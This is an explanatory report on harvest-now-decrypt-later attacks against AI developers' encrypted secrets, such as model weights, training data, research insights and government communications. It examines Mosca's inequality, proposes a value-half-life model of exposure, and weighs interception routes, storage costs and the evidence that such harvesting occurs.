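# Harvest-now-decrypt-later and how long AI secrets need to stay secret

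## What harvest-now-decrypt-later is and which AI secrets it concerns

Harvest-now-decrypt-later is an attack in which an adversary records encrypted communications today, stores them, and reads them years later, once there is a way to break the cryptography that protected them. Some writers call it store-now-decrypt-later or retroactive decryption. Most of them expect the break to come from a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer can. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026), a document from the body that standardises internet protocols, also allows for "some other cryptanalytic breakthrough".

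The usual examples of data at risk are medical histories, legal files and financial archives. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) lists these as the most exposed because they must stay confidential longest. AI developers and the governments that deal with them hold secrets that range in size from a single page to enormous files, and it is much harder to say how long any of these will be worth stealing.

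### How an encrypted transfer works

Suppose an AI company has trained a model at one site and wants to run it at another. It has to send the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, over a line that other people can tap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a line of ten gigabits per second can carry in a little under half an hour.

The company encrypts the file with AES, the standard method of symmetric encryption. "Symmetric" means that both sites use the same secret key, the first to scramble the file and the second to unscramble it. AES is fast enough for terabytes of data, but the second site needs the key before it can read anything. If the company sent the key over the same line, anyone listening would get it too. A courier could carry the key, but couriers are impractical for a company with thousands of connections an hour.

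Key exchange solves this. It is a public-key method, meaning that each side keeps one number private and computes from it a public number that anyone can see. In a toy version with small numbers, both sites openly agree to use the number 2 and to take remainders after division by 11. The first site secretly picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder, 5. The second site secretly picks 3, computes 2³ = 8, and sends 8. The first site then raises the 8 it received to the power 4, and the second raises the 5 it received to the power 3. Both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 5 and 8, but not the private numbers or the shared secret.

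To get the result, the eavesdropper must work backwards from 5 to the exponent 4. Mathematicians call this finding a discrete logarithm, and with a number as small as 11, anyone can do it by trial and error. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method finishes in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve key exchange, which the company in the example uses, replaces the multiplication with an operation on the points of a curve. The structure stays the same, but the numbers can be much shorter for the same strength.

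On the internet, all this usually happens inside TLS, the protocol that secures web pages and much other traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies that the connecting side first sends a message containing its public share, and the other side replies with its own. Both sides derive the symmetric keys from the two shares and encrypt everything they send after that. The two opening messages are unencrypted because no shared key exists yet.

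Key exchange alone does not prove who is at the other end, so an impostor could complete one with the first site. TLS prevents this with a digital signature, a value that the second site makes with a long-term private key and that anyone who knows the matching public key can check. The second site signs a record of the opening messages, and the first site checks the signature before it sends any weights. The signature only has to resist forgery until that check. Stebila and colleagues note that a quantum computer could decrypt old sessions but that "session authentication cannot be retroactively broken", so forgery becomes a danger only once such a computer is running.

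In an older mode of TLS, the connecting side encrypted a secret under the server's long-term public key. Anyone who later obtained the matching private key, by hacking or by court order, could decrypt every session that had relied on it. Forward secrecy prevents this because the two sides make fresh private numbers for each session and delete them afterwards. Every public-key exchange in the current version of TLS has this property, as Rescorla records, and the July 2026 revision also forbids reusing key shares across connections. The guarantee holds only if both sides erase their secrets.

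### Why the recorder attacks the key exchange

Forward secrecy protects against a thief who steals a stored key, but much less against someone who can calculate the deleted key from the public shares in the recording.

In the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer do this. *Post-Quantum Security* (Barzen and Leymann, 2024) explains that Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms and also breaks RSA, the other major family of public-key methods. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. The paper's textbook example multiplies 47 by 59 to get 2,773, whereas real products run to hundreds of digits. A single quantum computer threatens both families because one of the two problems, factoring and the discrete logarithm, reduces to the other.

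Barzen and Leymann also point out that nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, although no efficient method is known. Confidence in RSA rests on a long record of failed attacks, which is good evidence but not proof. It therefore makes sense to consider the collapse of today's public-key cryptography by any method, with a quantum computer as the most likely one.

AES is much less vulnerable to quantum attack than RSA and elliptic curves. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, a faster way of searching through possible keys. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reports that Grover's algorithm cuts the effective strength of AES with a 128-bit key to 64 bits, while Shor's algorithm cuts that of RSA and elliptic curves to zero. The 64-bit figure makes the danger seem nearer than it is, because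 the search would still take about eighteen billion billion steps and is hard to divide efficiently among several machines. A company that is worried can use 256-bit keys, which bring the effective strength back to 128 bits.

The attacker recording the traffic therefore doesn't try to break AES. As Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, the adversary "targets the key exchange, not the bulk cipher". They measured the opening exchange of a TLS 1.3 connection at about 2,160 bytes. If the two-terabyte weights file were sent over a single connection, that exchange would make up about a billionth of the recording, and the key recovered from it would decrypt the rest.

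If the company had carried the AES key to the second site on a memory stick, the transferred data would be safe, because a recording would contain no key exchange to break. But encrypted data stored on a disk is exposed if the owner has encrypted its AES key with an RSA key and someone copies both the data and the encrypted key.

### Record, keep, decrypt

Mothukuri and Parizi divide the attack into three phases.

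In the first stage, the adversary records encrypted traffic. This requires access to the network, such as through a fibre tap or a cooperative internet provider, and storage for the data, but no code-breaking ability. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that passive recording sets off no alarms and leaves no forensic trace, which also makes it hard to say how much of it goes on. Joint guidance from three US agencies, cited by Mothukuri and Parizi, warns only that adversaries may be doing this to critical infrastructure. That caution seems right, because when victims have nothing to find, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence in either direction.

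In the second phase, the adversary stores the recording. Good ciphertext looks like random noise, so it doesn't compress, and two terabytes of weights take up two terabytes in the archive. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate storage at about $12 per terabyte per year, based on commercial cloud rates, which they chose as a deliberately high estimate for a state. At that rate, storing the weights costs about $24 a year, or under $500 for twenty years. The adversary must also keep the opening messages of the connection exactly as sent, because the session keys depend on every byte of them.

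Only the last phase, decryption, needs the quantum computer. It uses the public shares in the recording to recover one of the private numbers the two sites deleted. An ordinary computer can then derive the AES keys, as either site would have, and decrypt the file. Forward secrecy forces the adversary to repeat the quantum step for each session, which makes decryption more work but doesn't prevent it.

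A machine that can do this to the keys in real use is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. None is publicly known to exist. Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that present machines are "much too small and unstable" to threaten cryptography, and that NIST does not know how close a dangerous one is. He adds that long-lived information is exposed from the moment someone sends it. If the company changes its encryption next year, the copy in the adversary's archive will still be protected only by the old encryption.

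### What can replace the key exchange

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve quickly. NIST finished its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, the one for agreeing on keys, relies on systems of linear equations with small random errors added. Barzen and Leymann explain that the errors make it very hard to solve a system that a student could otherwise solve.

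Post-quantum methods are new and may have undiscovered flaws. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, was broken during the evaluation. Many engineers therefore prefer a hybrid key exchange, which runs an elliptic-curve exchange and a post-quantum exchange together. In the construction of Stebila and colleagues, the two parties concatenate the resulting secrets and derive the session keys from the combined value. An adversary has to break both exchanges to read anything, so if the post-quantum one turns out to be flawed, the sender is no worse off than today.

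Use of the hybrid has spread quickly on the web. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has switched it on for every domain it serves, though Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* notes that connections use it only when both the browser and the server support it. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* gives 52 percent coverage for 2025 and attributes the growth to browser updates. This growth is weak evidence about the transfer in the example, because no browser is involved when two data centres exchange a weights file. Somebody at the company has to choose the new method at both ends.

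### Four kinds of AI secret

Model weights are the first kind of AI secret. A frontier model's weights take up roughly one to several terabytes, depending on how many there are and how many bytes each uses. Anyone who has the complete file can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it, including to remove its refusals.

Training data is what the model learned from: web text, code, licensed books, images, video, conversations with users, and answers written or graded by paid experts. Fifteen trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes each, take up sixty terabytes. Video can bring a collection to petabytes (thousands of terabytes), and storing one petabyte costs about $12,000 a year at the price above. An adversary can gather public web pages for itself, so a few gigabytes of private conversations or expert-written solutions may be worth more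 to it than all the rest.

An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better. It might be a change to the architecture, a recipe for mixing the data, or a good value for a hyperparameter, which is a setting engineers fix before training starts. For example, one researcher might tell another that large training runs stop failing if the learning rate rises more slowly over the first few thousand steps. That message would fill a page at most, perhaps three kilobytes, which is only slightly larger than the opening exchange of the TLS connection that protects it. The message is easy to store but hard to find in the archive, because it looks like any other short encrypted message.

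Government communications here are the messages and documents about AI that officials exchange with each other, other governments or developers. A public institute might send a ministry its test results on how well an unreleased model breaks into computer networks. A trade ministry might circulate its negotiating position on chip exports. These files range from a few kilobytes for a message to tens of megabytes for a long report with annexes. Unlike the other three kinds of secret, they are often worth stealing because they reveal what particular people knew, what they feared and how much they would have conceded.

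The four secrets range in size from a page to a petabyte, a factor of hundreds of billions, but a state could afford to store any of them for decades. The more important difference is their secrecy lifetime, which is how long each must stay secret after someone sends it. Mosca's inequality, a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, compares that period with the time left before the encryption fails, to judge whether a secret will still matter when it can be read. A weights file might be obsolete by then, while a diplomatic message might still do harm.

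## Mosca's inequality and what it leaves out

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, a short note that grew out of a conference talk in Tokyo, reduced the problem to three lengths of time, all in years. He called the secrecy lifetime x. The migration time, y, is how long an organisation needs to replace its vulnerable cryptography with methods that resist a quantum computer. The collapse time, z, is how long it will be until a quantum computer "or some other method" breaks the public-key cryptography in use now. The organisation should worry if

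x + y > z

Mosca estimated the odds of a quantum computer in the same note, but the words "or some other method" also cover a breakthrough on ordinary computers. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, measure a cryptographic scheme's strength by the resources required by the most efficient known attack, so a newly discovered attack can lower the measured strength but never raise it. A mathematical discovery could therefore shorten z suddenly, without new hardware.

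### Which messages are exposed

The inequality can be derived from a single message. Let today be year 0, and suppose the message is sent in year t, which is negative for past years. The message has to stay secret until year t + x, and the break comes in year z. If t + x is greater than z, the adversary can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

That applies only to messages sent under the old encryption. The last of these is sent in year y, when the organisation finishes its migration. Setting t = y in the condition above gives y + x > z, which is Mosca's inequality. The inequality therefore holds if the last message sent under the old encryption will be exposed. If that message is safe, every earlier one is too, because the need to keep it secret ends sooner.

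The same reasoning shows how many years of messages are exposed, which the inequality alone does not. The earliest exposed message has t + x just above z, so it was sent in year z − x. The exposed messages run from year z − x to year y, a span of x + y − z years.

| Condition | Messages exposed | What an instant migration would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ z | None | Nothing, since no message is at risk |
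| x + y > z, but x ≤ z | Only later ones, from year z − x to year y | It would remove all the exposure |
| x > z | Today's, those of the past x − z years, and all those until year y | It would protect future messages only |

An organisation whose messages must stay secret for ten years (x = 10) and which needs four years to migrate (y = 4) has a problem if the break comes in five years (z = 5), because 10 + 4 is greater than 5. Messages sent from five years ago (5 − 10 = −5) until the migration ends four years from now are exposed, nine years' worth in all.

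A message sent six years ago is safe because its required ten years of secrecy end in year 4, a year before anyone can break its encryption. One sent four years ago must stay secret until year 6 but will become readable a year before then. One sent three years from now will become readable two years after it is sent, when it still needs eight more years of secrecy.

Five of the nine years are already in the past. If the organisation replaced all its encryption tonight, it would protect the four years of messages it has yet to send, but not those an adversary has already recorded. The five years are an upper limit. If the adversary only started recording two years ago, the archive holds only two years of past traffic. A long secrecy lifetime is so much worse than a slow migration because the organisation can speed up the migration, but the past part of the window, x − z years, doesn't depend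 on y.

If y is greater than z, the organisation will still be using the old encryption after an adversary can break it, and the adversary can read new messages almost as they arrive. The formula correctly counts these messages as exposed, but their exposure has little to do with harvesting.

### The secrecy lifetime is not a cliff

Mosca's rule treats x as a strict cutoff. If x is 10 years, a message that an adversary reads after nine years and eleven months counts as a full loss, but one read after ten years and one month counts as no loss.

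Some secrets do behave like this. A payment card number is worth little once the card has expired. In other fields the law sets a date. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) takes its values of x from published rules where it can. It gives payment data a secrecy horizon of roughly five to ten years, and health data the length of the patient's life, even where the law lets a hospital destroy the record sooner. For migration time, it assumes some months to two years for cloud payment systems, and equipment lifecycles of ten to more than twenty years for industrial and embedded systems. Because these figures differ so much, a single deadline for everybody makes little sense.

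A training recipe gradually loses value as rivals discover parts of it and better methods replace others, and no statute sets how long it must stay secret. An organisation that has to pick a single x for the recipe can count the time until it has lost half its value or until it has lost nearly all of it, and the two choices give very different answers from the inequality.

One connection also carries more than one kind of secret. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argues that software should now treat any key exchange without post-quantum protection as potentially compromised, because it is very hard to ensure that everything sent over a connection, or encrypted in a file, has a shelf life of less than three years. A log file that nobody would want next month might contain a password that someone is still using in five years. For a recording, x is the shelf life of its longest-lived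 content, which the sender may not know about.

### The collapse time is not a date

Nobody knows z, so anyone who applies the rule has to guess. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for securing networks between an organisation's distant sites, handles this uncertainty in two ways. It runs the calculation with z at 5, 10 and 15 years, which it calls planning scenarios rather than predictions. It also converts the margin x + y − z into a score from 0 to 5, instead of only checking whether it is positive. A margin of −5 years or less scores 0, a margin of zero scores 2.5, and a margin of 5 years or more scores 5. With x = 10 and y = 4, the three scenarios give margins of 9, 4 and −1, and scores of 5, 4.5 and 2.

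This is better than a yes or no, because a system that passes by a single year still shows up as a concern. But the five-year width of the slope is a convention that doesn't reflect how likely any of the three dates is. A planner who gets 5 under one scenario and 2 under another still has to decide which to believe.

*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) calls Mosca's inequality "a binary rule on a point estimate" and replaces the single date for z with two probability curves fitted to a survey of experts, one for an early arrival and one for a later one. Their midpoints are 10.2 and 14.8 years from now. With z at either midpoint, a message sent today that has to stay secret for five years passes Mosca's test comfortably, and the rule treats its risk as zero. But Shaw's curves put the chance of a break within those five years at about 22 percent for the early arrival and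 8 percent for the later one.

For a secret that has to last thirty years, the same curves give a chance of 93 to 96 percent, though Shaw warns that anything past fifteen years is extrapolation. The rule and the distribution roughly agree in this case. The point estimate is most harmful for secrets whose lifetime is somewhat shorter than the guessed z, because they get classified as safe when they are only probably safe.

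Shaw also examined which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in the estimated loss. The test cases were four public software systems: a national identity platform, a banking platform, a medical records system and a demonstration web shop. For one key set of data in each, such as the medical records system's off-site backups, the value of the data and the rate at which new data flowed in explained 73 to 91 percent of the uncertainty. The arrival date explained only 3 to 17 percent. Shaw based the assumed inputs on public documentation, and the percentages depend on how wide a range each input gets, so I would not rely on the exact figures. The overall pattern makes sense, though, because when data must stay secret for thirty to fifty years, the encryption will almost certainly be broken before that period ends, and the exact year has little effect on the estimated loss.

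### The adversary's costs and the ordinary thief

Blanco-Romero and colleagues object that Mosca's inequality doesn't account for the resources an attack requires. It classifies a message as vulnerable or not, but an adversary has a limited budget and must choose which messages to attack. They propose measuring both storage, which they find cheap, and quantum work, which is the number of keys the adversary must recover multiplied by the machine time for each.

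The time needed to decrypt a recorded session depends partly on how many key exchanges it contains. SSH, the protocol engineers use to log in to remote machines, can repeat its key exchange during a session. At the most frequent setting tested, a five-megabyte session contained 37 exchanges, each of which would need its own run of Shor's algorithm. If each run took an hour, decrypting the whole session would take 37 hours, compared with one hour for a session with a single exchange. Mosca's inequality doesn't account for this difference.

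The criticism is right, but it matters more for some secrets than for others. The first code-breaking machines will probably be scarce, so recordings will have to wait in a queue. For a recording far down the queue, the effective collapse time is z plus the wait. The most valuable recordings will go first, so their wait is close to zero. Blanco-Romero and colleagues also leave the cost of tapping the line out of their own model, because it varies too much with the adversary's position. For many adversaries, that cost may be the main obstacle.

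Mosca's inequality also leaves out the risk that someone steals the secret without a quantum computer. An adversary who can break into the server this year doesn't need to wait for one. Shaw models ordinary theft and the quantum break together, with only whichever happens first causing the loss. If ordinary thieves succeed against a data store at a rate of 20 percent per year, the secret has about a 14 percent chance of surviving them for ten years, so a quantum computer arriving then would add little to the total risk.

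The quantum threat is therefore greatest, relative to ordinary theft, for data that thieves rarely reach but that travels over a connection someone can tap. In Shaw's identity platform, ordinary theft of the enrolment records sent from registration centres has an expected cost of about $10,000 per year, while later decryption has an expected cost of about $800,000 per year. These figures rest on assumed inputs, but they illustrate how ranking data only by present-day attacks can miss the risk of later decryption.

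### A model in which value fades and the date is uncertain

The model below is this report's own. It keeps Mosca's question, whether a secret will still matter when an adversary can read it, and answers with a fraction instead of a yes or no: the share of the secret's original value that will be left, on average, at the moment of decryption. It needs three inputs:

- h, the value half-life: the number of years in which the secret loses half of its remaining value to an adversary.
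- d, the delay: the number of years from now before which no break will come.
- λ (lambda), the break rate: the constant yearly chance of a break after year d, if it hasn't happened yet.

Strictly, λ is a continuous rate, so a λ of 0.1 gives a 9.5 percent chance in any one year rather than 10 percent, just as continuous interest differs from yearly interest.

If a secret's value halves every h years, the fraction left t years after it is sent is 2^(−t/h). The same curve can be written as e^(−δt), where e is about 2.718 and δ (delta) is the rate at which the value declines. This rate is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 divided by the half-life h, so a half-life of two years gives a δ of about 0.35 per year.

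Nothing can happen before year d, but the secret goes on losing value. When a break first becomes possible, the share left is 2^(−d/h).

The chance that no break has happened by s years after year d is e^(−λs), and the chance that the break falls in a short interval at that point is λ · e^(−λs) times the length of the interval. If the break falls there, the share of value left is 2^(−d/h) · e^(−δs).

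To get the average, multiply the share left at each possible moment by the chance that the break comes at that moment, and add up the results for all s from zero onwards. The factor 2^(−d/h) is the same every time, so it can stay outside the sum. Inside it are λ · e^(−λs) and e^(−δs), which multiply to λ · e^(−(λ+δ)s). The area under a curve e^(−as), from zero to infinity, is 1/a. So the sum comes to λ / (λ + δ), and the whole result is

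expected share of value left at decryption = 2^(−d/h) · λ / (λ + δ)

The first factor accounts for the value the secret loses during the years when it is certainly safe. The second compares the rate at which the break approaches with the rate at which the secret's value fades. If the two rates are equal, half of the value left in year d survives on average. If the value fades nine times as fast as the break approaches, a tenth survives.

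Here is what the formula gives with d = 5 and λ = 0.1, illustrative values that put the break fifteen years away on average.

| Value half-life (h) | Share left in year 5 | λ / (λ + δ) | Expected share left at decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| 2 years | 18% | 0.22 | 4% |
| 10 years | 71% | 0.59 | 42% |
| 30 years | 89% | 0.81 | 72% |

A planner who used the average break date instead would underestimate how much value is left for the adversary. With a half-life of two years, a break in exactly fifteen years leaves about 0.6 percent of the value. The model gives 4 percent, about seven times as much. The difference comes from the early breaks. A break in year 6 leaves the adversary far more value than one in year 15, and a break in year 24 can't offset that because the value can't fall below zero. With a half-life of ten years the gap is small, 35 percent against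 the model's 42.

The formula omits migration time because it describes a single message sent today. For a message sent t years from now, with t less than d, the safe period shrinks to d − t, and the expected share grows by a factor of 2^(t/h). With a half-life of two years, a message sent in year 4 has an expected share of 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for one sent today. So even an organisation whose secrets have a short half-life has reason to finish its migration, since the last messages it sends under the old encryption will have aged the least when an adversary becomes able to decrypt them.

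Rufino, Marcelino and Garcia (2026) also derive a ratio of one rate to the sum of two in *A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat*. Their rates are how fast an attacker exploits the harvested data and how fast the data becomes useless, given that the quantum computer has arrived. They multiply the ratio by the chance that the machine arrives within a fixed shelf life, so their model has a cliff as well as decay. The formula above is closer to Shaw's, which adds up the chance of a break at each moment, weighted by a factor that shrinks exponentially. Shaw's factor represents ordinary theft and financial discounting, and the data still becomes worthless at the end of its lifetime. Shaw's formula becomes the one above if the factor represents fading value instead, the cut-off is removed, and the break rate is constant after a delay.

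### What the formula assumes

Three of the assumptions make the result too high, and each has a simple correction. The first is that the adversary captured the whole message. If the chance of that is only 30 percent, the expected share falls to 30 percent of the figure in the table. The second is that the adversary decrypts the recording on the day of the break. A wait of w years multiplies the result by 2^(−w/h), so a one-year wait reduces it by 29 percent for a secret with a two-year half-life but only 2 percent for one with a thirty-year half-life. The third is that λ stays constant forever, which makes an eventual break certain. If there is a one in five chance that the break never comes, the correction is to multiply the result by 0.8.

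The constant rate is harder to defend. Progress in building quantum computers tends to accumulate, so the yearly chance of a break should rise over time, as it does in both of Shaw's curves. Compared with a rising rate that has the same average break date, a constant rate makes a break more likely in the first years after d, so it tends to overstate the danger to secrets that lose their value quickly. Choosing a later d partly corrects this.

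A secret's value also doesn't always fade smoothly. A private remark can be worth nothing for ten years and then a great deal when the person who made it runs for office. A half-life describes such secrets poorly, though it is a reasonable summary for technical knowledge that competitors are steadily overtaking.

The formula also treats the fading and the break as independent, but for AI secrets they may not be. If AI systems speed up research in general, they could both make today's models obsolete sooner and bring the break forward. The first effect would reduce the risk from harvested data and the second would increase it, so accounting for both means changing h, d and λ together.

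No data exists to settle these choices. Rufino and colleagues, whose company sells their index, point out that there is no collection of confirmed harvest-now-decrypt-later cases to calibrate it against. The output is only as accurate as the estimates of h, d and λ, so small differences between two secrets should be ignored. But a difference as large as that between 0.4 percent and 72 percent would remain under almost any reasonable change to the assumptions.

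## How encrypted AI traffic is captured, stored and later opened

The half-life model assumes that an adversary has a complete recording of the encrypted traffic and can decrypt it on the day the encryption is broken. Whether this is realistic for a given AI secret depends on which line the secret travelled over and how many separate keys protected it there.

### Lines that an outsider could tap

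Model weights leave the training site when a developer copies them to the sites that run the model. If the developer rents those sites, the copy also enters a cloud company's network. Large companies send much of this traffic over fibre that they own or lease, but the fibre still runs through ducts, landing stations and other companies' buildings. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that American and British agencies were copying traffic from the links between Google's data centres. Google had not yet finished encrypting those links.

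Today such a link often has two layers of encryption. The network equipment at each end can encrypt everything on the fibre, commonly with MACsec, a standard for protecting a single link, or with IPsec, which protects traffic between whole networks. Inside that, the program that copies the file adds TLS or SSH. IPsec normally starts with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the method behind the toy example with the numbers 2 and 11, so a quantum computer could open it. With MACsec, an engineer can instead enter the same starting secret into both devices. An outsider recording that fibre then gets only AES-encrypted data, with no key exchange to attack and no way to tell where one file ends and the next begins. The outsider also can't reach the TLS session inside, even though it may be vulnerable.

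That protection ends at the next device. If the file then travels over a second line with weaker link encryption, an adversary can tap that line.

Training data arrives over more scattered connections. Data vendors and contractors upload their work over TLS, some of them from home. Users' conversations travel to the AI service over TLS or QUIC, a newer protocol that carries the TLS 1.3 key exchange inside its own packets. Often a content-delivery company decrypts the conversation at a site near the user and encrypts it again before sending it to the developer. An adversary can then record the encrypted traffic on either connection, and a post-quantum key exchange on the first does not protect the second.

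Staff mostly share algorithmic insights through messaging, email and code repositories, and their laptops may be on a hotel network. Workplace chat usually relies on TLS between each laptop and the chat provider. End-to-end encrypted apps add an inner layer that only the participants can open, so an adversary would have to break both layers. Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that Apple has already moved iMessage's inner layer to post-quantum methods.

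| Secret | Line an outsider could tap | Usual encryption | What the recorder must break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Between data centres, or developer to cloud host | MACsec or IPsec outside, TLS or SSH inside | Both layers, which is hopeless if MACsec uses a key entered by hand |
| Training data | Supplier to developer, or user to AI service | TLS or QUIC | One key exchange per connection |
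| Algorithmic insights | Staff laptop to chat, mail or code server | TLS or SSH, sometimes with end-to-end encryption inside | One exchange per connection, or several where there is an inner layer |
| Government communications | Between departments, or public institute to developer | TLS for ordinary mail, dedicated devices for classified networks | One exchange per connection for ordinary mail; for classified networks it depends on how officials deliver the keys |

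### Stored files and wrapped keys

An adversary can also copy an encrypted file from a disk, a backup or a discarded drive. The copy may not include a key exchange, so the quantum threat depends on how the owner protected the file's AES key.

A storage system typically generates a new AES key for each file and encrypts the file with it. It then encrypts, or "wraps", that key under a second key and stores the wrapped key next to the file. By default, the large cloud storage services use another AES key for the wrapping and hold it in separate, guarded hardware. A thief who copies the file and its wrapped key would have to break AES, which Shor's algorithm can't do. With 256-bit keys, the copy should stay unreadable for as long as its contents matter.

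If the AES key that encrypts a file is itself encrypted with an RSA or elliptic-curve public key, a thief with a quantum computer can work out the matching private key, decrypt the AES key and use it to decrypt the file.

The two main standards for encrypted email, S/MIME and OpenPGP, encrypt each message's symmetric key with the recipient's public key, which the recipient may keep for years. Because there is no forward secrecy, a single quantum calculation that recovers the matching private key opens all the mail encrypted to that public key. If a researcher emails a training recipe with S/MIME, it is well protected from eavesdroppers today but poorly protected from anyone who stores the message and later gains access to a capable quantum computer.

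Symmetric wrapping can also leave a key exposed in transit. When a server needs to read the weights file, it requests the AES key from the key-management service, which unwraps the key and usually returns it over TLS. An adversary with a copy of the encrypted file and a recording of that short session could break the session's encryption, read the 32-byte key and decrypt two terabytes of weights. Whether a file is safe from quantum attack therefore depends on how its key has been transmitted as well as how it is wrapped.

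### Evidence that anyone is harvesting

The US agencies warn only of the possibility of harvesting. Tech Monitor quotes a similar view, that harvesting by hostile actors is "a sensible working assumption". In the same article, Andersen Cheng, founder of the encryption start-up Post-Quantum, claims that the heads of several Western intelligence agencies have warned that it is happening now. His claim shouldn't count for much, because it is second-hand and his company sells encryption to protect against this threat.

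Published American rules are better evidence because they set out what an agency may do with an intercept it cannot read. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, normally has to delete certain intercepts involving Americans after about five years. Section 7 of the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) makes an exception for anything that appears to be encrypted, which the agency may keep for any period in which it is "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis". A five-year limit starts when the agency decrypts it. An email recorded in 2026 and decrypted in 2040 could stay in the files until 2045.

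The exception is older than the current worry about quantum computers. emptywheel (2013), a blog on surveillance law, reproduced earlier NSA wording under which the upkeep of cryptanalytic databases "requires retention of all communications that are enciphered". Congress wrote a similar exemption into law in 2014. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications* sets a five-year limit for a broad class of intercepts but exempts a communication that is "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". It also exempts communications between people who are all believed to be foreigners, so the limit doesn't protect an AI developer with no American staff, whether or not its traffic is encrypted. ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has since released procedures approved in March 2025, which are newer than the 2024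 text.

When few people used encryption, an exemption that let the NSA keep ciphertext covered a small and suspicious part of the traffic. Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so the same exemption covers most of what an agency could intercept. But it doesn't show how much ciphertext the NSA keeps, or whether it is keeping any to decrypt with a quantum computer. The countries that American AI developers worry about most don't publish comparable rules.

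Mothukuri and Parizi point to two incidents in which internet traffic took an unusual route. In June 2019 a Swiss data-centre operator, Safe Host, leaked more than 70,000 routes, and traffic for several large European mobile networks passed through China Telecom for over two hours. In April 2020 the Russian operator Rostelecom announced routes for more than 8,000 blocks of addresses, some belonging to Google, Amazon and Cloudflare, and drew in their traffic for about an hour. An hour is long enough to record a two-terabyte file sent over a ten-gigabit line. Mothukuri and Parizi acknowledge that configuration errors can cause such leaks, and there is no public evidence that China Telecom or Rostelecom kept a copy of the traffic. Network engineers worldwide can also see rerouting on that scale, so a spy who could tap a cable quietly would probably not choose it. Transfers between a developer's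 own data centres would probably not have been affected, since private links don't depend on public routing.

There is no publicly proven case of a state recording encrypted traffic and holding it for a future quantum computer. Proof would probably require a leak from inside an agency. Kosuri (2024), in *Detecting “Harvest Now, Decrypt Later” Attacks Using AI/ML Models*, asked a NIST mailing list whether machine learning could detect the practice. John Preuß Mattsson replied that governments have long collected encrypted traffic for later analysis, and that nobody can detect passive collection of wireless signals without finding the receiver. A cable's owner has a better chance of detecting collection, because some equipment can sense an intrusion into the fibre, though governments restrict its export. A developer that leases its fibre would have to rely on the owner to check for intrusions.

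The evidence suggests that a capable state probably harvests the encrypted traffic of targets it already watches. There is little evidence of how much of an AI company's traffic anyone has collected.

### What the archive costs

Blanco-Romero and colleagues start from an estimate that people and businesses send about 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) over broadband each year. At $12.16 per terabyte per year, the price of a cloud archive, storing 1% of that traffic for a year would cost about $1.1 billion. Storing 10% would cost about $11 billion, and storing all of it would cost $107 billion. These figures exclude the cost of intercepting the traffic.

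A state can store traffic for less in its own tape library than in the cloud. The paper gives a one-time price of $5.25 per terabyte for the tapes. At that price, tape for one percent of a year's traffic would cost about $460 million. The state would also have to pay for the building, drives and staff, which the cloud price already includes. This type of tape lasts more than fifty years in storage, so the state doesn't have to keep copying the archive onto new disks.

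Storage costs grow each year because an adversary that harvests annually has to keep the earlier recordings too. Over ten years, the first harvest needs ten years of storage, the second needs nine, and so on down to one year for the last, which adds up to 55 years. If traffic and prices stayed flat, keeping one percent of the traffic in the cloud would cost about $59 billion over the decade. In 10,000 simulations with traffic growing by 20 to 30 percent a year and annual storage price changes ranging from a 10 percent rise to a 20 percent fall, the total was in the tens of billions of dollars, up to roughly a hundred billion.

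They call storage "economically trivial" next to the cost of decryption. That seems too strong for the whole internet, since $107 billion a year is more than most countries spend on defence, but it is clearly right for a chosen target. Storing the two-terabyte weights file costs about $24 a year at the cloud price. An 18-terabyte tape cartridge costs around $94 and holds nine such files, which is about $10.50 per file.

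Staff messages cost even less to keep. A three-kilobyte message and its TLS handshake take up a little over five kilobytes, so a billion of them would take about five terabytes and cost about $60 a year to store. An adversary who can tap the right line therefore has no financial reason to be selective, and can record everything the company sends and sort through it later.

Someone who wants to sort traffic during collection can use the addresses at both ends and the size and timing of each transfer, all of which are visible. TLS also exposes the name of the server the user wants, unless both sides support Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides it. The extension helps most when the service shares its addresses with thousands of others behind a content-delivery network. It would do little to hide a transfer of model weights between two addresses that belong to the same AI company.

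TLS and SSH also negotiate the key-exchange method unencrypted. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that this lets an adversary discard sessions with post-quantum protection and keep only those it expects to decrypt. As more traffic moves to the new methods, the archive gets cheaper to store, and more of it comes from developers that were slow to switch.

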